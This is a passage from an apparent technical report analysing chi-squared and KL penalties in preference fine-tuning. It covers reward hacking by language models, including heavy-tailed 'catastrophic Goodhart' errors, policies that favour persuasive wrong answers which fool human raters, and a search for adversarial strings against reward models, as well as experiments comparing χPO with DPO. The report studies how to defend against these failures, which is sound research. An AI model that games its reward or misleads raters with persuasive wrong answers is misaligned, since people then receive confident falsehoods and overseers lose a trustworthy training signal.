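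In the four-response example, a policy that favours $a_2$ looks bad under the first reward function, and one that favours $a_1$ looks bad under the second. At $\beta = 0.1$ the pessimistic method gives $a_0$ a probability of 0.83 and the two unseen responses 0.08 each, for a true reward of 0.498, compared with 0.36 for χPO. Pessimism does better here because it accounts for which reward functions the data allow, whereas the chi-squared penalty depends only on how rare each response is.

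Searching over policies and reward functions together is hard when the policy is a language model. Several groups have instead reversed the order of the search, first picking the reward function whose best policy scores lowest and then returning that policy. This leads to a simple method that adds to DPO a supervised loss, which rewards the model for keeping a high probability on the reference policy's responses.

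The two orders are equivalent if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. The rewards that a neural network can represent need not form a convex class. In the example, the DPO policies for the two reward functions differ only by swapping $a_1$ and $a_2$, which are equally likely under the reference policy, so their supervised losses are identical and the method can still return the policy that favours the worthless response. If the class also contained the average of the two reward functions, which gives $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ a reward of ½ each, the method would find the pessimistic policy. Huang and colleagues prove that, without convexity, DPO plus a supervised loss can do as badly as DPO alone.

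### Faster rates on the penalized objective

Other work appears to show that learning with a KL penalty takes far less data than these results suggest. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) study learning from a fixed set of responses with noisy scores, and extend their results to comparisons. They show that the amount of data needed to come within $\Delta$ of the optimum grows like $1/\Delta$ instead of $1/\Delta^2$, so halving $\Delta$ doubles the data needed instead of quadrupling it.

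But they measure the shortfall on the penalized objective, the true reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, with $\beta$ fixed. This objective is flat near its maximum, so a small error in the policy costs only its square. For the chi-squared penalty, if no response is dropped, an error in the reward shifts each density ratio by $1/\beta$ times that error, measured from its average. The shortfall is then

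$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat t - t^*)^2\big] = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

where $\hat t$ and $t^*$ are the learned and optimal ratios. When the penalty does drop responses, the right-hand side is an upper limit. The squared reward error $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks like $1/n$, which explains the faster rate. No coverage coefficient appears, because the average is over the reference policy.

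Coverage returns as soon as we ask about true reward. Since $\hat\pi$ comes within $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$ of the best penalized score, any comparison policy satisfies

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \le \beta D(\pi_c) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

The best choice of $\beta$ makes the right-hand side $\varepsilon\sqrt{D(\pi_c)}$, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and grows with the distance of $\pi_c$ from the reference policy. The faster rate is therefore consistent with Theorem 3.1. Halving the loss of true reward requires four times as much data and half the penalty strength. Zhao and colleagues note that learning to maximize unpenalized reward takes at least on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples.

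The KL penalty alone does not guarantee the faster rate. The learned policy's shortfall is at most $1/\beta$ times the average squared reward error under some policy between the learned and optimal ones. With ordinary reward estimates, overrating a response could shift the learned policy toward responses with almost no data, so the data would have to cover every intermediate policy that could result. Zhao and colleagues avoid this requirement by subtracting an uncertainty margin from each estimated reward. If the resulting estimates are never too high, the average can be taken under the optimal policy, so the data need to cover only that policy.

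| Penalty | Reward estimates | Data for a penalized shortfall of $\Delta$ | Policies the data must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | pessimistic | grows like $1/(\beta\Delta)$ | the optimal one |
| Chi-squared | ordinary | grows like $1/(\beta\Delta)$ | none |
| Forward KL | pessimistic | grows like $1/(\beta\Delta)$ | the optimal one |

Zhao and colleagues prove that dependence on coverage is unavoidable under KL. They also show that KL's rate returns to $1/\Delta^2$ when $\beta$ is smaller than $\Delta$, so the advantage disappears if the penalty is weak. Chi-squared removes the coverage requirement because it keeps both the learned and optimal policies close to the reference. In their simulations and in a test on images of handwritten digits, changing the reference policy affected the shortfall much more under KL than under chi-squared.

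The forward-KL result comes from *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026). Forward KL needs a separate proof because its curvature, $1/t^2$, approaches zero as the density ratio $t$ grows. It can also lead to responses that the reference policy never produces, and data from that policy cannot reveal their rewards. The solution is to exclude those responses in advance.

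When there are only a few possible responses, the pessimistic algorithm averages the observed scores for each response and subtracts a margin inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. With four responses and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.45 after 100 observations and 0.045 after 10,000. An unseen response gets a reward of zero.

Pessimism for language models requires an estimate of uncertainty that doesn't depend on counting observations, because nobody can count them for every possible paragraph of text. Zhao and colleagues point to approximations for neural networks. Huang and colleagues doubt that such methods can follow the theory faithfully at the scale of language models. Their chi-squared penalty requires only the probabilities that the fine-tuned and reference models give to a response, which developers can compute.

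Suppose a model rewords a common answer in a way that the reference policy would almost never use. A reward model may still score the new wording accurately because it resembles answers in the data. A good estimate of uncertainty would account for this resemblance, but the chi-squared penalty treats the rewording like any other response that is equally rare under the reference policy.

### Applying the penalty without training

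Developers can also use a chi-squared penalty when the model answers a prompt, without changing its weights. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* does this with the rejection sampling described earlier, using a reward model's scores. The loss of true reward is again at most $\beta D(\pi_c) + \varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the reward model's error for that prompt.

The usual alternative is best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ draws. If scores rarely tie, its coverage coefficient is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or roughly $n/2$. Increasing $n$ from 100 to 10,000 therefore raises the coefficient about a hundredfold and the worst-case reward error about tenfold. The KL divergence rises only from 3.6 to 8.2, so it is a poor indicator of the increase in worst-case error.

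Under best-of-$n$, each extra draw pushes the policy further towards responses with high proxy rewards. Under rejection sampling, $\beta$ fixes the target policy, and extra draws only make it more likely that one will be accepted. Developers can therefore use more computation without increasing their exposure to the reward model's errors. But they still have to choose $\beta$, and they use computation on discarded draws for every prompt.

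### Preferences without a single reward

All these guarantees assume that every response has a reward and that people tend to choose the response with the higher reward. Real preferences can go in circles, with most people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A natural goal is then to find a minimax winner, a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent.

Huang and colleagues prove that covering a minimax winner is no longer enough. They construct two problems with the same reference policy. In each, some minimax winner has density ratios of at most 2. Yet for any algorithm and any amount of data, the expected gap from a minimax winner is at least 1/8 in one of the two problems. (They measure the gap by how much the best opponent gains against the policy, plus how much the policy loses to its worst opponent.)

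A simpler example shows why. The reference policy produces A and B equally often and never produces C. People are evenly split between A and B. In one world, C ties with A and always beats B, so A is a minimax winner. In the other world, C ties with B and always beats A, so B is a minimax winner. The data look the same in both worlds, and any mixture of A and B loses to C at least half the time in one of them. The Bradley-Terry model rules this out, because if A and B tie, C must do equally well against both.

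Huang and colleagues' iterative version of χPO, in which the policy repeatedly plays against itself, succeeds under the stronger condition that every policy has some nearly best reply close to the data. The data need not cover every policy.

### Collecting new comparisons

When developers can collect more human judgements during training, they can check the responses that the policy has started to produce more often. In the four-response example, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ almost always gives $a_2$. People would choose $a_0$ over $a_2$ 62% of the time, but the wrong reward function predicts 38%. After about 25 new comparisons between the two responses, the observed choices would typically be 20 times as likely under the true reward function as under the wrong one.

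Wu and colleagues analyse this online setting for any divergence with an invertible link function that satisfies $f'(0) = -\infty$, which excludes pure chi-squared and total variation. In each round, their first algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, collects a preference between them, and refits the reward. It also adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses whose estimates are uncertain, so that the policy generates them more often. This is the opposite of pessimism, and it makes sense only because the next round of judgements can correct an estimate that is too high.

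They measure success by regret, the total shortfall on the penalized objective over $T$ rounds. It is at most of order

$$\frac{\mathcal{C}_f}{\beta}\, d\, \log(NT/\delta),$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d$ measures how often new comparisons can still be surprising. For linear rewards, $d$ itself grows like $\log T$. If $d$ stays bounded, regret grows with the logarithm of $T$, so the average shortfall per round soon becomes small.

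The divergence affects the bound through $\mathcal{C}_f$, the largest value of $1/(t f''(t))$ over all responses and candidate rewards. This expression is the Arrow-Pratt coefficient from the attention models, so $\mathcal{C}_f$ is 1 for KL and the largest density ratio for forward KL. That ratio is 66 for the rare response in the earlier three-response example at $\beta = 1$. For the mixed chi-squared penalty, $\mathcal{C}_f$ is below 1, but the advantage over KL is small when $\beta$ is low because the coefficient in Wu and colleagues' scaling is $1/(1+2t)$, which is close to 1 for any response that the policy has nearly dropped.

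The second algorithm needs no explicit estimate of uncertainty. It samples more often where a small error in the reward would change the policy most, as measured by the derivative of the inverse link function. In simulations with ten actions, it did better than the first algorithm, and both had smaller shortfalls with the mixed penalty than with KL. But each shortfall is measured against that penalty's own objective, so the comparison doesn't show which penalty leads to more true reward.

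A chi-squared penalty is easiest to justify when developers have a fixed set of comparisons and no reliable estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. With such an estimate, combining pessimism with a KL penalty can do better, because it doesn't assume that the reward model is equally unreliable for every rare response. Collecting new comparisons is better than either approach if developers can afford it, since new data can correct the reward model's errors instead of only limiting their effects.

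## Heavy-tailed and systematic errors in the reward

The guarantee for χPO assumes that the proxy reward's error shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but some errors don't. If people reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, more comparisons only make the reward model fit that preference more precisely. A reward model can also be very wrong about responses too rare to appear in the data.

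### High proxy reward at almost no divergence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as the sum of true quality $V$ and error $X$, so $U = V + X$. A reward is heavy-tailed if, under the reference policy, the probability of a score above $x$ falls more slowly than $e^{-ax}$ for every $a > 0$. Power laws are heavy-tailed and normal distributions are not.

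If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. We can construct one by choosing a high threshold $s$ and raising the total probability of all responses scoring above $s$ to $c/s$. Those responses contribute at least $c$ to the average reward. The KL divergence is about $c/s$ times the logarithm of their density ratio. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than $s$, so for fixed $c$ the divergence approaches zero as $s$ rises.

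Suppose the error is unrelated to true quality and exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for $x \ge 1$. With $c = 10$, raising the probability of responses whose error exceeds $s$ has these effects.

| Threshold $s$ | Reference probability | New probability | Gain in proxy reward | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 50,000 |
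| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 | 500,000 |

True quality stays the same throughout, and a larger $c$ would give a larger gain. Kwa and colleagues show that even if error and quality were related, the average of a light-tailed true quality couldn't move far when the KL divergence is small. They call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

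The exponential formula fails in this example because its normalizing constant, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, is infinite for every $\beta$ when the reward is heavy-tailed. No optimal policy exists, however strong the KL penalty.

Light-tailed errors can be harmless. If quality and error are independent and both normal with standard deviation 1, the KL-optimal policy raises the average of each by $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, both rise by 2, at a KL divergence of 4. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that true quality grows without limit as $\beta$ falls, provided that quality has no upper bound and the error is light-tailed and independent of quality. However, this result requires the error to have tails thinner than exponential. If the error exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, which counts as light-tailed, no optimal policy exists for $\beta$ below 1.

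Independence matters too. In one of their examples, true quality is standard normal, but the proxy is noisy only for responses of middling quality, between −1 and 1. If we keep only responses with a proxy reward above some threshold and keep raising that threshold, nearly all the survivors come from the noisy middle. Their average quality therefore levels off. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, because selection still favours the better responses within the middle group.)

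A quantilizer selects responses above a threshold, so a hard cap on the density ratio has a related weakness. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavy tail, the average quality of the selected responses falls back to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. The cap still limits the harm from any hidden cost, but a loose cap brings almost no benefit.

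### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters (based on Pythia) and one with 7 billion (Starling). Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores for random strings was ambiguous, but the chat model is the more realistic reference policy.

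Sampling reveals little about the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method developed for attacking language models. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model, which is very large for a gain of about 0.02 in average reward.

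This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart only in those two models. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Training also cannot exploit extreme responses until it finds them, and it would almost certainly never sample a one-in-a-trillion response by chance.

If real reward models are light-tailed, something other than heavy tails must explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are related, so that features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse.

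### Which rewards each penalty can withstand

In the table above, the chi-squared divergence grows while KL vanishes, so a chi-squared penalty would rule out those policies. The conditions below show how heavy a tail each penalty can handle. They are derived here from the convex conjugate, and published results cover only parts of them.

By the definition of the conjugate, $st \le f(t) + f^*(s)$ for every $t \ge 0$. Setting $s = (r-\lambda)/\beta$, multiplying by $\beta$ and averaging over the reference policy gives

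$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \lambda + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[f^*\!\left(\frac{r-\lambda}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

If the right-hand side is finite for some $\lambda$, the penalized reward is bounded across all policies. The converse holds for the penalties below because, by convex duality, the smallest value of the right-hand side over $\lambda$ equals the best achievable penalized reward.

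| Penalty | $f^*(s)$ for large $s$ | What the reward must satisfy under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, Jensen-Shannon, total variation | infinite beyond some $s$ | bounded above |
| KL | $e^{s-1}$ | finite average of $e^{r/\beta}$ |
| Power penalty of order $p > 1$ | grows like $s^{p/(p-1)}$ | finite moment of order $p/(p-1)$ |
| Chi-squared, mixed chi-squared | grows like $s^2/2$ | finite variance |
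| Hard cap at $M$ | $Ms$ | finite mean |

Here, a power penalty of order $p$ means that $f$ grows like $t^p$, and only the upper tail of the reward matters. The penalties in the first row all have a finite $f'(\infty)$. This bounds the penalty per unit of probability, even for the rarest responses, so an unbounded reward eventually exceeds it.

Hölder's inequality gives a similar ordering when developers fix a budget for the divergence instead of a penalty strength. With $q = p/(p-1)$, the average size of the error $X$ under the new policy satisfies

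$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|X| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[t\,|X|\big] \le \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[t^p]\big)^{1/p}\, \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|X|^q\big)^{1/q}.$$

At $p = 2$ this is the Cauchy-Schwarz step behind the coverage coefficient. As $p$ grows, the term in $t$ approaches the largest density ratio and $q$ approaches 1, which gives the quantilizer's bound. As $p$ approaches 1, $q$ grows without limit, and under KL even finite moments of every order aren't enough.

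In the example, the error exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, so only its moments below the third are finite. A power penalty therefore needs an order above 1.5 to limit how much optimization raises the average error. The chi-squared penalty meets this condition. If the reward consists only of the error and $\beta = 1$, optimizing under chi-squared raises the average error by the error's variance, 0.75, whereas under KL the increase has no limit. The weaker penalty that Huang and colleagues used in most of their training runs has order 1.25, so it needs a finite fifth moment and doesn't limit the increase here. Averaging the conjugates of KL and chi-squared doesn't limit it either, because the average contains KL's exponential.

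*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves results for the gap between KL and the power penalties, using rewards whose tails shrink like $e^{-x^\theta}$. When $\theta$ is below 1, these rewards have finite moments of every order, but the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is infinite. The paper limits the Rényi divergence, $\frac{1}{p-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[t^p]$, which amounts to limiting the first factor in Hölder's inequality, and shows that the reward then stays finite where a KL limit fails. For online learning with a KL penalty, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees that allow for a misspecified reward, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails as an open problem.

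Many learned rewards are bounded, or developers clip them. A bounded reward meets every condition in the table, but the size of the bound still matters. Suppose we clip the errors in the example at 20. Their average under the reference policy is 1.5. At $\beta = 1$, optimizing against them with a KL penalty raises the average to almost 20, while a chi-squared penalty raises it by only 0.65. A much larger $\beta$ would make the KL penalty safe, but the right value depends on the rarest errors, which developers know least about.

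Clipping the reward can also create errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward stops falling once its losses reach a certain size. The agent would then treat a ruinous loss as no worse than a large one.

### Systematic errors of moderate size

A reward can mislead even if it has no extreme values. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer 50% of the time, a plainly wrong answer 45% of the time, and a persuasive wrong answer 5% of the time. The persuasive answers fool people, so the proxy reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a plainly wrong one, and 3 for a persuasive wrong one. The proxy still looks useful because its correlation with correctness is 0.48.

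| Penalty | Highest share of correct answers | Setting that achieves it | Share falls below 50% when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 52% | $\beta \approx 5$ | $\beta < 2.9$ |
| KL | 55% | $\beta \approx 2$ | $\beta < 1.07$ |
| Chi-squared | 77% | $\beta = 0.65$ | $\beta < 0.22$ |
| Hard cap | 91% | $M \approx 1.8$ | $M > 10$ |

The comparison is fair in that it uses each penalty's best setting, but finding that setting in practice requires knowing which answers are correct. The ranking of the penalties depends on overrated answers being rare, and the penalties that do best here would also suppress rare answers that deserve their scores.

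*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains the mechanism under a KL penalty by splitting the reward into a true part and a spurious part. Fine-tuning reweights responses by their true reward, as intended, but also by a factor that depends on how the spurious part varies among responses of the same true quality. At $\beta = 1$ in the example, training multiplies the weight of correct answers by $e \approx 2.72$ and the weight of wrong answers by $0.9 + 0.1e^3 \approx 2.91$ on average, so the share of wrong answers rises even though only one in ten of them is persuasive.

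### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that people choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in ordinary circumstances. They require only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation $\rho$ under the reference policy. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy earns.

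Let $\hat Z$ and $Z$ be the proxy and true rewards, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Then $\hat Z - \rho Z$ has variance $1 - \rho^2$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat Z - \rho Z] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(t-1)(\hat Z - \rho Z)\big] \le \sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)\,D(\pi)},$$

where $D$ is the chi-squared divergence. Rearranging gives a lower bound on the true improvement:

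$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z] \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat Z] - \sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)\,D(\pi)}\right).$$

(Laidlaw and colleagues omit the ½ from the chi-squared divergence, so their version doesn't have the 2.) The right-hand side is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that maximizes this bound can't have less true reward than the reference policy, as long as $\rho$ is correct.

The bound can be very pessimistic. For best-of-$n$ sampling with a normally distributed proxy reward, we can calculate how high the correlation must be for the bound to guarantee any improvement. The last column assumes that the two rewards are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5.

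| $n$ | Gain in proxy reward | Correlation the guarantee needs | True gain at $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.93 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.99 | 1.62 |

The bound must hold even for the worst pattern of errors. A proxy that has a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward can still overrate a one-in-a-million response by about 140 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

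Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the original guarantee weak against an adversarially chosen reward. They find the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation and train against it. Their bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z] \ge \rho\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat Z] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{2D(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat Z]^2}.$$

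The revised bound comes from splitting the true reward into $\rho \hat Z$ and a part uncorrelated with the proxy. Only departures from the reference policy that the proxy doesn't explain can do harm, so the bound subtracts the explained part from the divergence. The revised bound is never weaker than the original, though both guarantee an improvement in exactly the same cases. For best-of-10 at $\rho = 0.5$, it raises the worst case from −0.50 to −0.42.

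The two bounds differ most for the policy that a chi-squared penalty selects. If the penalty is strong enough that no response's probability falls to zero, that policy has $t - 1 = (\hat r - \bar r)/\beta$, so the second term of the revised bound is zero. The change in average true reward then equals the covariance of proxy and true rewards divided by $\beta$. In the example with persuasive answers, the covariance is 0.175, and at $\beta = 1$ the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 67.5%. With a penalty this strong, any proxy positively correlated with the true reward improves the average true reward. Correlation alone no longer guarantees an improvement once the penalty is weak enough that some responses get zero probability.

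For language models, the correlation has to hold among responses to the same prompt. A proxy that gives high scores to easy prompts and low scores to hard ones might correlate well with true quality overall, yet rank the responses to each prompt backwards. Preference comparisons also don't determine how scores compare across prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score before measuring the correlation removes this problem.

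### Comparing situations as well as actions

Laidlaw and colleagues measure the divergence between occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Comparing only the actions taken in each state can miss large changes in which states the policy reaches. In their simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the reference policy when only actions are compared, but its patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

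They prove that no penalty on the average f-divergence between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every environment. In the core of their counterexample, an agent almost always starts in a good state, and one of its actions leads permanently to a bad state that the proxy overrates. If the reference policy takes this action 1% of the time and the agent's horizon is about 100 steps, it spends half its time in each state. Doubling the probability to 2% raises its time in the bad state to two thirds, but the KL divergence at each decision is only 0.004. With a horizon of 1,000 steps and probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the time shares are almost the same and the divergence falls to 0.0004.

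The counterexample relies on averaging over steps, since the KL divergence summed over the whole horizon is about 0.13 in both versions. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two kinds of divergence are equal for every $f$ when a model is fine-tuned on single responses, because the prompt doesn't depend on the policy and the model's answer is a single action. They expect the two to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools, since such a model's actions affect its later inputs.

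### A penalty as protection against changed rewards

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, interpret the penalty as a game. The agent picks a policy, and an imagined opponent then lowers some rewards and raises others to hurt it. The opponent may subtract $\Delta(y)$ from the reward of each response only if $\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\Delta] \le \beta D_f(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ for every policy $\pi'$. For the agent's own policy $\pi$, this immediately gives

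$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \Delta] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The penalized score is therefore a guaranteed minimum under every reward function the opponent could create. Under KL, the opponent can choose only changes $\Delta$ for which the reference policy's average of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ is at most 1. The worst permitted change equals $\beta f'(t)$ plus a constant, so the opponent lowers the reward most for the responses that training has favoured most. At an optimal policy, this change leaves the agent indifferent among all the responses it still gives.

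In the earlier example, the policy gives a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time. Under KL, the worst change lowers that response's reward by $9.2\beta$ and barely alters the others. Under chi-squared, it lowers that reward by about $9{,}950\beta$ and raises the others by $50\beta$. Chi-squared gives wider protection but a lower guaranteed score, $50\beta$ below the policy's proxy reward compared with $0.08\beta$ under KL. Such a policy would therefore almost never be optimal under a chi-squared penalty.

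For common responses, the KL penalty can be larger than the chi-squared penalty. If a prompt has two equally likely responses, always giving one of them incurs a penalty of $0.69\beta$ under KL and $0.5\beta$ under chi-squared, so KL offsets a slightly larger loss.

This reading describes which reward errors a penalty covers, but it gives no reason to think that a real reward model's errors are among them. In the example with persuasive answers, the KL-optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ raises the probability of the overrated answers about sevenfold, from 5% to 36%. The worst change that the penalty covers therefore lowers their reward by about 2, but their reward is 3 too high.

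### When the reference policy is part of the problem

Every bound in this section measures improvement over the reference policy, and every penalty is zero when the policy equals the reference. If the reference policy already gives a persuasive wrong answer 40% of the time, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of 0.92 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.75 from the reference. At $\beta = 0.1$, either penalty subtracts less than 0.1 from the reward. An f-divergence depends only on how probabilities change, so the penalty for making a common response more likely is the same whether the response is good or bad.

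The same guarantees are much more valuable when the reference policy is good. Laidlaw and colleagues note that if the reference policy is nearly optimal, so is any policy for which their bound isn't far below zero. But the correlation gives no information about responses that the reference policy never gives. Liu and colleagues point out that the worst-case reward for such responses can be arbitrarily low, and their theorem applies only to policies that never give them.

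*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that KL control is a last resort because it still maximizes a faulty reward, only over a smaller set of policies. It proposes correcting the reward instead, and notes that some developers have successfully trained reasoning models on rule-based rewards with no KL penalty. A rule that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem is harder to exploit with persuasive answers than a learned reward is, but few of the tasks people give language models have such a rule.

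## Experiments with trained language models

Derivations give the optimal policy under a penalty, but training only approximates that policy, and a real reward model's errors may not follow any of the patterns in the last section. Experiments can test whether a different penalty stops quality from falling during long training and whether it keeps a model's answers varied. Most of the experiments below use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

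### χPO against DPO on summarization

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human preferences between summaries. Their reference policy was a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model already fine-tuned to summarize. They trained it with two penalty strengths and three training lengths, using three random seeds. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's summaries with a baseline, and the table gives the win rates with their standard errors.

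| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

The first row is the usual setting for DPO, and the difference between the methods there is well within the error. The difference grows when training continues for longer or the penalty is weaker. In the two-epoch runs, DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch and then fell, while χPO's rose smoothly and levelled off. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* had documented the same rise and fall for direct methods in 2024. χPO also declines with longer training at $\beta = 0.05$, losing eight points between the second and fourth epochs.

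χPO scores 56.5% against 55.8% when each method uses its best setting, which is no evidence of a difference, and 48.0% against 0.5% when each uses its worst. The experiment therefore supports χPO as a safeguard against a badly chosen penalty strength or training time, but gives little reason to expect better summaries from a well-tuned run. The safeguard could still be valuable to developers who can't measure true quality accurately enough to tune well.

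The results table doesn't include the reference policy's win rate, so we can't tell whether χPO at $\beta = 0.005$ improved the summaries or merely avoided making them worse.

### Comparing methods at the same divergence

The same $\beta$ constrains χPO more than DPO, because χPO's mixed penalty is stricter than KL. If the rewards for a prompt span one point, the largest optimal density ratio at $\beta = 0.05$ is 21 under the mixed penalty and 485 million under KL, as calculated earlier. At $\beta = 0.005$, the ratios are 201 and about $10^{87}$. Most of the χPO runs appear to have used the weaker power of ¼, which raises χPO's limits to about 194,000 at $\beta = 0.05$ and 1.6 billion at $\beta = 0.005$. Reducing $\beta$ tenfold still loosens DPO's constraint far more than χPO's.

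Huang and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the reference policy, averaging over two of the seeds, and found that χPO stayed much closer to it than DPO did at the same $\beta$. They regard this as an advantage, but it also means that part of χPO's lead could come from staying closer to the reference policy, which DPO could do with a larger $\beta$ or fewer training steps.

One could separate these explanations by training each method over a range of penalty strengths, saving checkpoints throughout, and plotting true quality against divergence for every checkpoint. If the two curves coincided, the chi-squared term would be working like early stopping, whereas a higher curve for χPO would mean that it was choosing better responses at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the KL penalty in reinforcement learning and found that the penalty did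 not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

A comparison of penalties can depend on which divergence is held equal. At equal KL divergence, a KL penalty gives the highest possible proxy reward, as the three-response example showed, but not necessarily the highest true quality. Matching the chi-squared divergence would favour the chi-squared penalty in the same way. It would also be harder, because estimating an expected density ratio for long responses can take over 100,000 samples. Plotting against KL is practical, but the case for a method would be strong if it led at equal KL divergence and also at equal chi-squared divergence.

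Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate for χPO and DPO, but this may not tune them equally well, because a rate that suits one loss may not suit the other. At the reference policy, χPO's link $t + \log t$ changes twice as fast with $\log t$ as DPO's link does. χPO also has an extra setting to tune, the power in its link.

GPT-4o judged both methods' summaries, so a bias in its judgments matters only if it favours one method. That could easily happen when one model has moved much further from the reference model. For example, if GPT-4o rated longer summaries higher, a method that produced them would gain an advantage that might not hold with human readers.

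### Chi-squared and KL with a separate reward model

Laidlaw and colleagues came closer to tuning the penalties equally by using the best strength for each one. They trained language models with PPO against a small reward model and measured true quality with a larger one. They also tested four simulated tasks, including the insulin-dosing problem described earlier, with five seeds for each combination.

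Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is also the form in their guarantee. In this report's scaling the penalty is $\lambda\sqrt{2D}$, which rises steeply near the reference policy and more slowly farther away. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the proxy reward can increase by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$, where $\sigma$ is its standard deviation under the reference policy. When $\lambda$ is at least $\sigma$, no policy can therefore score higher than the reference policy once the penalty is subtracted. For language models, they tried values of $\lambda$ from $\sigma$ down to $\sigma/10{,}000$. They searched a wider range for KL because they had no theorem to guide the choice.

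| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 16.94 ± 0.07 |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −1.15 ± 0.05 |
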